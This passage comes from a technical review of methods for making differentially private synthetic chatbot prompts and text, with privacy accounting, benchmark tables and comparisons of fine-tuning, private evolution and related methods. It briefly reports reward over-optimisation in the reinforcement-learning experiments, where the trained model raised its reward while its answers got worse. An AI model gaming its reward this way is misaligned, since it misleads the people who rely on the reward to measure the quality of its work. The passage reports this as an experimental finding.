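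Clipping the gradients shortened the synthetic prompts. A prompt's loss is the sum of the losses for its tokens (words or parts of words), so long prompts tend to have larger gradients, which clipping shrinks more. With a low clipping length *C*, short prompts had relatively more influence, and the generator learned to write short ones. Raising *C* reduced this bias but added more noise, and Yu and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. The longest prompts come from users who paste in a contract or an email, so the bias affects an important kind of request for an assistant.

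### Matching the mix of requests

Compared with the real prompts, the million synthetic ones included too many on some subjects and too few on others, and the mismatch was greater with more noise. In a second stage, Yu and colleagues used the private data again to find out how common each kind of prompt should be.

They first converted the synthetic prompts into embeddings with a public model called Sentence-T5. An algorithm called k-means sorted them into 1,000 clusters of similar prompts and calculated the centre of each. This involved no further privacy loss because it used only synthetic text. Each real prompt then cast one vote for the cluster with the nearest centre. The result was a histogram of 1,000 counts, to which the program added random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If *h*ⱼ is the number of votes for cluster *j*, *N* the number of real prompts and *T* the number of synthetic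 prompts wanted, the program keeps

$$n_j=\max\left(0,\ \left\lceil \frac{T}{N}\,(h_j+z_j)\right\rceil\right),\qquad z_j\sim\mathcal N(0,10^2)$$

randomly chosen prompts from that cluster and discards the others. The half-brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the generator wrote 6,000 prompts asking for product descriptions, and 900 real prompts fell in that cluster. If the noise is −12 and *T* equals *N*, the developer keeps 888 of the 6,000. If the generator had written only 500, the developer would have to generate more. The collection therefore has to be large enough that even the scarcest cluster has enough prompts. To select 180,000 prompts, the researchers needed about 574,000 at the higher ε and 743,000 at the lower one.

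Part of the benefit comes from throwing away bad text. The cluster with the most votes contained questions about Python programming, while the one with the fewest contained a string of broken Thai, a garbled line of Chinese and a prompt of two hash signs. The generator had trained only on English prompts, so the noise probably produced these.

More clusters describe the mix in finer detail but leave fewer votes in each. With 1,000 clusters, the average is 180 votes per cluster, well above the noise, although the noise distorts small clusters more. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 100 to 2,000, adding clusters improved the match at first, but the gains then stopped or reversed.

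### Why the second stage costs so little privacy

Resampling raised ε from 2.86 to 2.91 in the stricter setting and from 5.94 to 5.98 in the looser one. Publishing only the histogram would give an ε of about 0.41 at the same δ. Resampling adds much less than this to the total because independent privacy losses partly cancel, as in advanced composition.

A rough calculation for the stricter setting shows the effect. The privacy of a release with Gaussian noise depends on the ratio μ between the largest change one record can cause and the standard deviation of the noise. One prompt changes one count in the histogram by 1 and the noise is 10, so μ is 0.1. Treated as one big Gaussian release, the fine-tuning run has a μ of about 0.60. Two such releases combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

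$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{0.60^2+0.10^2}\approx 0.61 .$$

A μ of 0.61 corresponds to an ε of about 2.90, close to the 2.91 from the accounting software. Adding the two values of ε would have given 3.27.

The histogram uses a small share of the privacy budget only because fine-tuning uses so much. If a company wanted a total ε of 0.5, the same histogram would use most of that budget, and the company would need to add much more noise to the counts.

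The reported privacy totals also leave out the privacy lost in choosing settings such as *C*. The researchers chose these by comparing results on the private prompts, and each comparison reveals a little about those prompts. When they repeated the search on public prompts, they found the same best settings except for *C*, so a company could probably do most of its tuning on public text.

Yu and colleagues also planted false telephone numbers and addresses in the training data, following the method of Yue and colleagues (a different team). Generators trained without DP reproduced some of these details when each appeared ten times and all of them when each appeared a hundred times. Generators trained with DP reproduced none, either in 100,000 samples or when given the words that preceded a planted detail. They ranked the details around 1,200th of 10,000 after ten copies and around 700th or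 800th after a hundred. Each figure is the smaller of two ranks, so a model that had learned nothing would average about 3,300th. With only two details per setting, chance alone would give ranks this low between one time in seven and one in four, so the test can't show whether the DP generators had learned anything from the copies.

### How closely the synthetic prompts matched the real ones

Yu and colleagues calculated MAUVE in two ways, from the frequencies of individual words and from Sentence-T5 embeddings, which reflect meaning. For comparison, they scored prompts from FLAN, a public collection based on standard language-processing tasks.

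| Prompts compared with the real ones | ε | MAUVE, words | MAUVE, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | none needed | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Synthetic, before resampling | 2.86 | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Synthetic, after resampling | 2.91 | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| Synthetic, before resampling | 5.94 | 0.942 | 0.912 |
| Synthetic, after resampling | 5.98 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
| Synthetic, before resampling | no DP | 0.983 | 0.991 |
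| Synthetic, after resampling | no DP | 0.989 | 0.999 |

After resampling, the synthetic prompts at ε = 2.91 matched the real ones better than the unfiltered prompts at ε = 5.94. The method also raised the score for meaning from 0.647 to 0.825 on film reviews and from 0.594 to 0.811 on medical abstracts, at an ε just below 4.

Part of the improvement in the last column is to be expected, because resampling adjusts the spread of texts across clusters, which is almost exactly what MAUVE measures. The word-based score is a more independent check, and it improved less.

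### Training an assistant on the prompts

Yu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on real or synthetic prompts, each paired with an answer written by GPT-3.5. They tested each model on 800 real prompts that were not in the training data. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a baseline model trained on FLAN prompts and chose the better. A win rate of 50 per cent means that a model did no better than the baseline.

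The last column below gives each model's gain over the baseline as a share of the gain from real prompts. This share is only a rough guide because win rates do not rise evenly with quality.

| What the 7B assistant learned from | ε | Win rate, % | Share of the gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts | no DP | 68.9 | 100 |
| Synthetic, resampled, 300,000 prompts | 5.98 | 68.1 | 96 |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 67.8 | 94 |
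| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 65.6 | 83 |
| Synthetic, not resampled | 5.94 | 62.7 | 67 |
| Real prompts, direct DP training | 5.94 | 60.7 | 57 |
| FLAN prompts (baseline) | none needed | 50.0 | 0 |

Resampling added about five points at almost the same ε. Training on the resampled prompts at ε = 2.91 also produced a better assistant than training on the unfiltered ones at ε = 5.94. The gain in MAUVE was therefore not just an artefact of the measure.

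The 1.1-point gap between real and synthetic prompts at ε = 5.98 could be due to chance, since with 800 test prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The model trained on synthetic prompts won 48 per cent of direct comparisons with the model trained on real ones, which is also close to even. The seven-point advantage of synthetic prompts over direct DP training is much less likely to be due to chance.

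Synthetic prompts did less well on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 public test prompts. The assistant trained on real prompts won 74.2 per cent of its comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 71.6 for the one trained on synthetic prompts at ε = 5.98, 64.9 for direct DP training and 63.9 for FLAN. By the same rough arithmetic, the synthetic prompts kept about three quarters of the real prompts' gain over FLAN, and direct DP training kept a tenth. This reverses the pattern in search, where the synthetic route lost less on unfamiliar tests than on the log's own queries. Yu and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval does not represent what users really ask.

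They also trained 13-billion-parameter assistants, and the one trained on resampled prompts at ε = 5.98 reached 74.0 per cent on the Chatbot Arena prompts. They did not train a model of that size on real prompts, so there is no baseline for measuring how much privacy protection lowered the larger model's score.

### Practising with reinforcement learning

For the second stage of training, Yu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps towards answers with higher rewards. They began with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Phi-1.5, that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model answered 300,000 prompts from one of several sources: real users, the generators with and without DP, or FLAN.

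Rewards and win rates, measured at intervals during training, closely followed the same course with private synthetic prompts as with real ones, while FLAN prompts gave worse results. With both synthetic and real prompts, rewards kept rising late in training while win rates, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, in which the model learns to raise its reward in ways that no longer improve its answers.

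The experiment used an existing reward model trained on public data, so it tests whether synthetic prompts are useful for training but not whether they preserve the preferences of the users in the log. Synthetic prompts also had a small practical advantage because the generators could supply 300,000 different ones. There were only 180,000 real prompts, so the model had to repeat some.

### What the log contributed

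The log supplied only the questions in the fine-tuning experiment. The assistants learned their facts, reasoning and tone from GPT-3.5's answers, which cost about $80 per 100,000. The win rate can therefore stay high despite errors in the synthetic prompts. If a generator turns a user's question about one Python library into a question about another, GPT-3.5 still writes a sensible answer, and the assistant learns something useful about programming. The errors would matter more if the company wanted to learn from the user's exact request, the chatbot's reply or the correction that followed, but Yu and colleagues discarded the replies and all later turns.

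GPT-4's judgments are similarly broad. Yu and colleagues cite research that found GPT-4's assessments as good as people's, and there is no particular reason to doubt the ranking here. But an average over 800 prompts mostly reflects common requests. If one user in a thousand asked for a certain kind of help, the test would contain about one such prompt, and an assistant could fail on it without visibly affecting the score.

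Direct DP training was also at a disadvantage in this comparison. It had to protect GPT-3.5's answers as well as the prompts, because an answer can reveal the question. The answers were usually much longer than the prompts, which the researchers suspect explains the poor result. The synthetic queries came from a 13-billion-parameter model, while the directly trained model had 7 billion parameters. A company could improve the direct method by using a larger model, but its annotators would still see the prompts.

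FLAN is a weak baseline for judging the log's value because its prompts come from academic tasks and look nothing like chat (its MAUVE score for meaning is 0.124). Like the search experiment, this one did not include a comparison with queries from a public model that had never seen the log. The closest substitute is Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on conversations that users had shared publicly on the website ShareGPT. The 7-billion-parameter version had a win rate of 64.1 per cent on the Chatbot Arena prompts, which is higher than unfiltered synthetic prompts or direct DP training achieved and only 1.5 points below the resampled prompts at ε = 2.91. On AlpacaEval, it beat every other model of its size, including the one trained on real prompts. Using the log clearly helped with its own users' requests, but a public source of real conversations provided most of the same benefit.

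### Smaller generators

A year later, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, tried resampling with much smaller generators on 180,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They trained very small language models (around ten million parameters) on the synthetic prompts and measured how often these models correctly predicted the next word of a real prompt. Zheng Xu worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.

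| What the small model learned from | No DP, % | ε = 4, % | ε = 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, trained directly | 28.9 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 XL with LoRA, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.5 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-2 Small | 26.1 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 Small, resampled | 26.8 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| BART-Base | 21.8 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| BART-Base, resampled | 23.4 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| CTCL, 140 million parameters | 22.5 | 19.6 | 19.2 |

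Resampling improved the private BART generator's results by less than one percentage point and did not improve private GPT-2 Small's. This is probably because resampling can only choose among the prompts that the generator wrote. LLaMA 13B wrote enough good prompts in each cluster, but if a small generator writes mostly poor prompts about cooking, for example, selecting the right number of them helps little.

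CTCL, the last row of the table, is Tan and colleagues' own system. They sorted Wikipedia into about 1,300 topics, each with ten keywords, and counted how many private prompts belonged to each topic, again adding noise. They then trained the generator to write a text from a topic's keywords. The developer can therefore request the right number of prompts on each topic instead of generating a surplus and discarding most of it. CTCL did far better than the other small generators at ε = 1, though it had also been trained earlier on 430 million public documents with descriptions attached.

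Accuracy fell much more here than the win rates did. Even with the largest generator, accuracy at ε = 4 was about a fifth lower than with real prompts and no privacy. Nearly all of that loss came from DP, since the same generator without it scored 28.5. Predicting the next word of a prompt depends on the particular words users choose, which noise tends to obscure. An assistant can answer well without predicting those words, so the loss is less worrying for a company that wants prompts for training an assistant than for one that wants to study how its users write or exactly what they ask about.

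### Longer conversations and newer models

Real users often need several attempts to get what they want, so much of the useful material in a chatbot log is in the later turns, which Yu and colleagues left out. There is less evidence about these turns. Tan and colleagues also tested synthetic text on Multi-Session Chat, a set of about 18,000 everyday conversations between people. Next-word accuracy was 38.8 per cent with real text and no privacy protection. At ε = 4, it was at best 30.3 per cent with synthetic text and 21.6 per cent with direct DP training. Resampling lowered the score for GPT-2 Small from 19.1 to 18.4 at the same ε.

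Chatbot conversations can be much longer. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Microsoft, used examples averaging 2,799 tokens from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between users and a chatbot. The generator, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, wrote its own conversations without reading the private ones and received a noisy score for how closely its output resembled them. For WildChat and a set of meeting transcripts, the researchers also rewarded it for matching the length of speakers' turns and the overlap in their wording. They tested the output by training BERT-Small and GPT-2 on it to predict the next word, so the study does not show whether an assistant would learn to handle long conversations better.

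Xu and colleagues also extend the argument about annotators to the training system, which still has to process private text during DP fine-tuning even though contractors never see it. Some organisations' rules forbid this. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, object to the more basic assumption that users trust one company to hold all their text. A chatbot provider normally has to receive its users' prompts to answer them, so this objection applies more strongly to text that would otherwise stay on people's phones and computers.

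No one seems to have repeated the win-rate experiment with current models. One obstacle is that outside researchers cannot apply DP fine-tuning to models such as GPT-5 that are available only through an online service, as *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) notes. A company that owns both the model and the log does not have this problem. Ponomareva and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the 2024 experiment, still consider DP fine-tuning the best way to produce private synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. Recent experiments with newer models mostly address narrower questions. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tests whether private synthetic text can improve a model's capabilities, and *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) deals with preferences between answers, using models such as Qwen-3-4B and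 Llama-3-8B.

The choice of model probably matters a great deal. The original LLaMA had no training as an assistant, so it could gain a lot from any large, realistic set of prompts with good answers. A current assistant can already write a cover letter or a Python script, so it has less to gain from the common requests that synthetic prompts reproduce well, and more from details that are new or particular to the company's users.

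## The view that no model needs to be fine-tuned on the log's text

Some researchers try to make a differentially private synthetic log without training a model on users' words. They use the log only to steer what a public language model writes. The systems they have built since 2023 do well with small datasets and strict privacy settings. Fine-tuning still seems to work better with a large log and a looser ε.

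### The case against fine-tuning

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* that fine-tuning rules out the best models, because companies such as OpenAI offer them only through an online interface (an API). Developers can apply DP-SGD to open models, but it computes a separate gradient for each example and uses large batches, which takes a lot of memory and time. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on the Yelp reviews took 1,764 hours of GPU time, although the model has fewer than a billion parameters. DP-SGD also needs many examples to outweigh the noise it adds, so a firm with a few thousand support requests may get very little from it.

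### Voting on a public model's proposals

Zinan Lin and colleagues proposed an alternative called private evolution in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), which dealt with images. Xie and colleagues adapted it to text as Aug-PE. A public model generates texts, and each private record counts as a vote for the text nearest to it. The model then writes variations on the texts with the most votes, and the voting is repeated.

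Suppose a chatbot log holds 70 requests and the developer wants two synthetic ones. The public model first proposes four. Each real request votes for the nearest proposal, just as it votes for the nearest cluster in Yu and colleagues' resampling. A program then adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each proposal's vote count.

| Proposed request | Votes | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
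| Write a cover letter for a job | 41 | −4 | 37 |
| Fix an error in a Python script | 23 | +7 | 30 |
| Explain a clause in a tenancy agreement | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| Write a poem about autumn | 0 | +12 | 12 |

The program keeps the top two requests. The model then writes a variation on each, perhaps a cover letter for a nursing job and a Python loop that never ends, which makes four candidates for the next round. If most of the people who wanted letters were nurses, the nursing version will win that round. The tenancy request, which matched six users' questions, ranked below a poem that nobody asked for and was dropped. In the next round, those users' votes go to the remaining request closest to theirs.

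The privacy calculation is also the same as for resampling, repeated for each round. Ten rounds with this noise give an ε of about 1.4 at a δ of one in a million. The company can count the votes on its own computers, so the model's owner sees only synthetic texts.

Most of the work in adapting the method to text went into keeping the proposals varied. Xie and colleagues put random keywords in the first prompts, such as "steakhouse" for restaurant reviews. To vary a text, they asked the model to paraphrase it or to fill in blanks where they had removed words. They also asked for a slightly longer or shorter text each time, so that the voting could adjust the lengths. The synthetic Yelp reviews had nearly the same spread of lengths as the real ones, whereas DP fine-tuning tends to produce text that is too short.

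### How much the votes add

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, 8,396 reviews of machine learning papers and 75,316 medical abstracts from PubMed. They trained small models on 5,000 synthetic texts for Yelp and 2,000 for each of the other two datasets, then evaluated them on real text. The private methods in this table used ε = 1.

| Source of the training text | Yelp, star rating, % | Paper reviews, subject area, % | Paper reviews, recommendation, % | Abstracts, next word, % |
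|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, DP fine-tuning | 68.7 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, private evolution | 66.5 | 38.1 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5, private evolution | 66.8 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3.5, prompts only, no private data | 62.3 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| All the real text, direct DP training | 66.8 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 30.4 |

When both methods used GPT-2, private evolution did almost as well as fine-tuning on the reviews but much worse on the abstracts, probably because GPT-2 had little medical knowledge. Private evolution did better than fine-tuning on three of the four tests when it used GPT-3.5, which the researchers could not fine-tune with DP. The scores of about 32 per cent for recommendations mean very little, since a classifier that always gives the most common answer scores 32.0.

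The fourth row gives results for a public model that had no access to the private data, a comparison the search and chat experiments lacked. Voting added 7.5 points for the subject area of a paper review and 4.5 for star ratings, but only about one point for recommendations and half a point for the abstracts. Most of GPT-3.5's advantage on the last two therefore came from its original training. Private evolution can score well because the public model is good, even when the log has contributed almost nothing.

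### Choosing each word from many private prompts

DP inference also leaves the model unchanged, but shows it the private text. The developer writes many prompts, each containing one or a few private records and a request for a similar text. For every prompt, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A program combines the scores across the prompts, picks one token, adds it to every prompt and repeats.

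The program limits each prompt's influence by clipping its scores. In the version described in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, it restricts each score to the range from −*c* to *c* and adds them up. If ℓᵢ(*v*) is the score that prompt *i* gives to token *v*, the total and the probability of choosing that token are

$$z(v)=\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_c\big(\ell_i(v)\big),\qquad \Pr[v]\propto e^{z(v)/\tau},$$

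where τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If each record appears in only one prompt, adding a record can raise one token's total by at most *c* and lower a rival's by at most *c*. The odds between the two tokens then change by a factor of at most e^(2*c*/τ), which gives an ε of 2*c*/τ for one token.

With *c* equal to 10 and τ equal to 200, one prompt can change the odds by a factor of about 1.1. If 200 prompts all shift the odds that much toward the same token, the factors multiply to about 485 million, and the program is practically certain to choose that token. The program adds no separate noise because language models already choose tokens at random.

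In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) used this built-in randomness to generate thousands of examples, whereas earlier work had generated fewer than ten at reasonable privacy levels. They also had a second model predict each token from the synthetic text alone. When its prediction agrees closely enough with the one from the private prompts, the program accepts it without using any privacy budget for that token. This helps most with structured data, where much of the text is predictable formatting.

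Each of the other tokens uses up some of the privacy budget, which limits how much text the method can generate. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private records yield about 25 texts of 200 tokens each at ε = 10. If the total number of tokens stayed the same, those records would yield several hundred search queries of eight tokens each, so the method may suit search logs better than chatbot logs.

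Two of the Google researchers, Bie and Syed (2025), later summarised the results in a company blog post, *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*. They report that the best fine-tuning did much better than DP inference on Yelp, but worse on a set of only 1,000 news articles. Given sixteen synthetic examples, GPT-3 classified 80.1 per cent of real articles correctly when the examples came from DP inference and 68.1 per cent when they came from a fine-tuned generator at the same privacy level. DP inference also produces its first text within minutes instead of hours, which is useful for trying out ideas.

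DP inference does not remove every objection to fine-tuning. The model still processes private text, which some organisations forbid. The developer also needs the scores for every possible token, which an ordinary API does not provide.

### Training on a private score

Xu and colleagues' DP-RFT does change the model's parameters, but through reinforcement learning on noisy similarity scores, so the model never reads private text. Instead of one vote per record, the program uses the similarity itself, which also shows how much better one text is than another. For a synthetic text *d* and private records *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, the score is

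$$R(d)=\frac1p\left(\sum_{j=1}^{p}\min\big(\mathrm{sim}(d,x_j),\,c\big)+z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\sigma^2c^2s),$$

where *c* is the highest similarity that counts and *s* is the number of texts in the batch. The noise has to grow with the square root of *s* because each private record affects the score of every text in the batch.

Xu and colleagues used 10,000 private WildChat conversations, batches of 128 texts and 200 training steps. At ε = 1, this meant adding noise of about 0.05 to each score. Training raised the average similarity from 0.27 to 0.30. That gain of 0.03 is smaller than the noise in a single score, but the model learned from some 25,000 scores, so much of the noise averaged out.

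To limit reward over-optimisation, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how well each text followed its prompt, and gave low-rated texts no reward. In a test on PubMed without privacy noise, removing this check raised similarity from 0.47 to 0.56 but lowered next-word accuracy from 38.3 to 36.9 per cent.

The table gives the results on WildChat, where small models learned to predict the next word from 2,000 conversations.

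| Source of the conversations | GPT-2, no DP, % | GPT-2, ε = 4, % | GPT-2, ε = 1, % | BERT-Small, ε = 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, direct DP training | 51.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen before training, no private data | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, private evolution | 42.4 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, DP-RFT | 45.3 | 45.4 | 45.0 | 13.9 |

Using the log made a large difference here. Private evolution raised GPT-2's accuracy by about ten points over ordinary prompting, and DP-RFT added another point and a half at ε = 1. For BERT-Small, the two methods performed almost equally. Direct DP training worked better for GPT-2 and much worse for BERT-Small, which was not designed to predict the next word and had to learn more from noisy gradients.

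Xu and colleagues call the first row DP fine-tuning and conclude that their method narrows the gap with it. But this baseline trains the small model directly on private text. They did not test a DP generator, so their results do not show whether DP-RFT can replace one.

DP-RFT's individual conversations resembled real ones more closely than private evolution's did, but as a set they covered the real distribution less well. On a standard distance between the synthetic and real distributions, where lower is better, DP-RFT scored 0.71 at ε = 1 and private evolution scored 0.38. Private evolution also better reproduced the mixture of short user messages and long replies. DP-RFT probably covers the distribution less well because it rewards average similarity. If 90 of 100 requests are about programming, a programming text can be close to most of the log, while a tenancy question is close to only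 a few records. With voting, the votes from those few records can at least all go to the same text. Assigning topics in the prompts reduces DP-RFT's problem, but only for topics that someone thought to include.

The extra WildChat rewards for turn length and overlapping wording also use the private conversations, but the published privacy analysis covers only the similarity scores. The stated ε may therefore not account for the privacy loss from these two rewards.

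DP-RFT used less compute than private evolution in this experiment. Training took 40 GPU hours and generating 2,000 conversations took about one more hour, while ten rounds of private evolution took 100 GPU hours. Private evolution generates a large pool of long conversations in every round and discards most of them.

### Private seeds, steering vectors and guided diffusion

Three methods from 2026 use the private text in other ways. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* starts from individual records. A program masks obvious personal details in each record, and a summarising model writes several more abstract versions of it. The program scores each version for similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores and keeps the version with the highest result. A public model then writes variations on that version, and filters remove any that are too similar to the private text.

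A small model trained on the method's output reached a next-word accuracy of 32.8 per cent on 8,948 Reddit posts about financial hardship, compared with 19.9 per cent for private evolution. This test used GPT-4o-mini as the generator, without selection noise. With GPT-2, also without noise, the method scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for fine-tuning. On PubMed, with GPT-4o-mini, the method was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of private evolution.

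The privacy claim is weaker than in the other methods. The formal guarantee covers the choice among the abstract versions, but all of them come from the same person's post. If a secret remains in the summary, it may be in every version, and choosing among them at random doesn't hide it. The later filtering also uses the private records without adding noise. Membership inference attacks did little better than guessing, which is reassuring but does not establish an ε for the whole process.

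*EPSVec* (2026) steers a model through its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The method averages the activations for private texts with a given label, does the same for texts the model wrote itself, and takes the difference. A differentially private version of this difference, called a dataset vector, then shifts the model's activations towards those of the private texts as it writes. By the post-processing property, the developer can use this vector to generate any amount of text without further privacy loss. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it too cannot be used with models available only through an API.

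In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) convert the private texts into embeddings, sort these into clusters and release only noisy cluster centres. They then turn each centre back into text with a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks, fills them all in, then repeatedly blanks out the weaker words and refills them. At each step, the program chooses the candidate whose embedding is closest to the centre and keeps the words that contribute most to the match.

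The comparison used the same two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, for every method, with 2,000 synthetic texts at ε = 1. The score for paper reviews is macro-F1, which gives each of the five possible ratings equal weight.

| Method | Paper reviews, LLaDA | Paper reviews, Dream | Abstracts, LLaDA | Abstracts, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evolution | 13.3 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| DP fine-tuning with LoRA | 20.1 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
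| Guided diffusion | 24.9 | 28.7 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

Guided diffusion clearly beat private evolution, but its lead over fine-tuning is less certain. Pang and colleagues point out that the diffusion models may have seen the PubMed abstracts in training. On the reviews, which were newer than the models, guided diffusion beat fine-tuning with one model and matched it with the other. On the abstracts, an ordinary GPT-2 Large generator with DP fine-tuning had scored 31.1 per cent, so some of the gap in the table probably comes from fine-tuning a diffusion model poorly suited to it.

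Pang and colleagues describe 34.6 per cent, the score from training on real abstracts, as the upper limit without privacy. Xie and colleagues report the same score for training on only 2,000 real abstracts. Training on all 75,316 gave 47.6 per cent.

### The reply from the fine-tuning side

A comparison based on 2,000 texts doesn't measure the benefit of a DP generator's unlimited output. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private evolution is, in practice, suited to producing no more texts than there are private records. With more proposals, each one gets fewer votes on average, while the noise on each count stays the same.

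Whether private evolution saves computing time also depends on how much text is needed. Xie and colleagues' GPT-2 Large generator took 1,764 hours to train, then seven hours to write 100,000 reviews. Private evolution took 27 or 139 hours to write the same number, depending on how many variations it tried. If generation time grows in proportion to the number of texts, fine-tuning starts to take less total time somewhere between 1.3 million and 9 million texts. A large search company could easily want that many queries, but a small firm probably never would.

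Ponomareva and colleagues give the following advice on choosing a method.

| | DP fine-tuning | DP inference | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | More than 10,000 records | Quick trials with short texts | Fewer than 5,000 records |
| Privacy setting | ε around 10 | Not advised for very strict limits | ε below 1 |
| Access to the model | Parameters | Scores for each token | Generated text only |
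| Amount of output | Unlimited | Limited by the privacy budget | Up to the number of private records |
| Private data unlike the public training text | Copes well | Copes moderately well | Copes badly |

Five of the eight researchers who wrote the 2024 DP inference paper also helped write this advice, so its preference for fine-tuning on large datasets is unlikely to reflect a bias against the alternatives. But the advice against DP inference for small datasets seems too general, since DP inference did better than fine-tuning when the dataset was 1,000 news articles.

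They also ask how anyone can write good prompts for data that nobody is allowed to read. The Yelp prompts used the site's publicly known categories and star ratings. A chatbot company knows in general what people ask for, but its staff's list of topics will tend to leave out uses they have not thought of.

Most of the practical reasons to avoid fine-tuning don't apply to a company with its own model and millions of logged requests. Private evolution still has one advantage there, because the company can count each record's vote as it arrives and then delete the record, whereas fine-tuning needs the whole dataset at once. The alternatives to fine-tuning are much more attractive for a hospital or a small business with a few thousand records.

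### What the public model never proposes

Private evolution assumes, as the 2023 paper on images states, that the public model has a reasonable chance of producing something close to the private data by itself. Voting makes such texts more common, and variations can bring them closer to the private data, but a record cannot vote for a text that the model never generates, such as one containing a product name invented after the model's training.

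Removing the privacy noise does not solve this problem. Pang and colleagues found that private evolution on PubMed improved only from 27.9 to 28.6 per cent without noise, and they conclude that the proposals are the main limit. Xie and colleagues' results for the subject areas of paper reviews support this conclusion. With GPT-2 Large, removing the noise raised private evolution from 38.1 to 42.1 per cent and the fine-tuned generator from 38.6 to 48.3. A looser privacy setting therefore helps fine-tuning more, because the generator can learn from the private words.

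DP-RFT relaxes the limit a little by making successful kinds of text more likely in later proposals, but the model still has to write something before the program can reward it. Guided diffusion and *EPSVec* can steer a model towards unusual meanings, but the model still has to produce the words itself. DP inference is a partial exception because its prompts contain the private words. A new name can get into the output if enough prompts in the same batch contain it, but if only one does, the other prompts will almost certainly outweigh it.

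## The case against: synthetic text can match the log's style without its knowledge

Training on private synthetic queries can improve a retriever or an assistant even if the queries contain only what the underlying model already knew. In June 2026, Peihan Liu and nine colleagues at Google and several universities published *ContinuousBench*, a test of whether synthetic text can teach a model facts that appear only in the private data. Synthetic text generated without DP passed on most of the facts, but text generated with DP passed on very few, even at an ε of 100, which is far too high to give meaningful formal protection. Three of the ten researchers, including Natalia Ponomareva, also helped write the survey that recommends DP fine-tuning for large datasets.

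### What earlier tests could not show

Liu and colleagues make three objections to the way researchers had tested DP synthetic text. One is that the base model could often already do the task. They ran three standard tests on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and compared its accuracy with and without training. In one test, the model predicts which of five recommendations a reviewer gave a research paper.

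| What the model trained on | IMDB film reviews, % | Yelp reviews, % | Paper recommendations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 95.5 | 51.3 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 55.4 |
| Synthetic text, no DP | 96.4 | 98.2 | 57.9 |
| Real text | 97.0 | 98.5 | 61.9 |

On the film reviews, real training data adds only 2.8 points, so synthetic text that taught the model nothing could still appear to work very well. Real data helps more on the paper recommendations, where the private synthetic text produced only about two fifths of the gain from real text. At least one of the older tests could therefore already reveal a sizeable loss.

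Critics also object that synthetic text can score well on the usual measures by matching style. A synthetic restaurant review can raise MAUVE, next-word accuracy or a topic classifier's score by sounding like a restaurant review, whether or not it contains any particular fact from the private data.

The third objection is that the synthetic text often came from a stronger model than the one trained on it. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, used a generator with 8 billion parameters to train a classifier with 110 million. The classifier may have learned from the generator's general knowledge rather than from the private reviews. The chat experiment has the same weakness, since larger models wrote both the prompts and the answers.

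### Invented creatures and recent news

*ContinuousBench* has two collections of text, each with questions that a model should be able to answer only after training on it. One of them, GEMINON, describes 600 invented creatures modelled on Pokémon. A program gave each creature a new name, height, weight and set of fighting statistics, and Google's Gemini model wrote articles about them. One article introduces Boreling, an ice-type creature known as the Frost Geminon, and a matching question asks for its classification. Each fact in the main test appears in about 200 articles, and a separate set of questions covers facts that appear in only one article.

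The other collection, NEWS, contains real articles from September 2025, after Gemma 3's training data ends. One question is who refereed the cricket match between India and Pakistan on 14 September. The answer is Andy Pycroft, but a Gemini model named someone else when it had no article to consult.

To find each news question's support count, Liu and colleagues retrieved articles that might contain the answer, showed them to a model, and counted those that changed its answer from wrong to right. The cricket question had 648 such articles, though the true number may be higher because the search can miss some. The main news test uses the 560 questions with a support count of at least 200.

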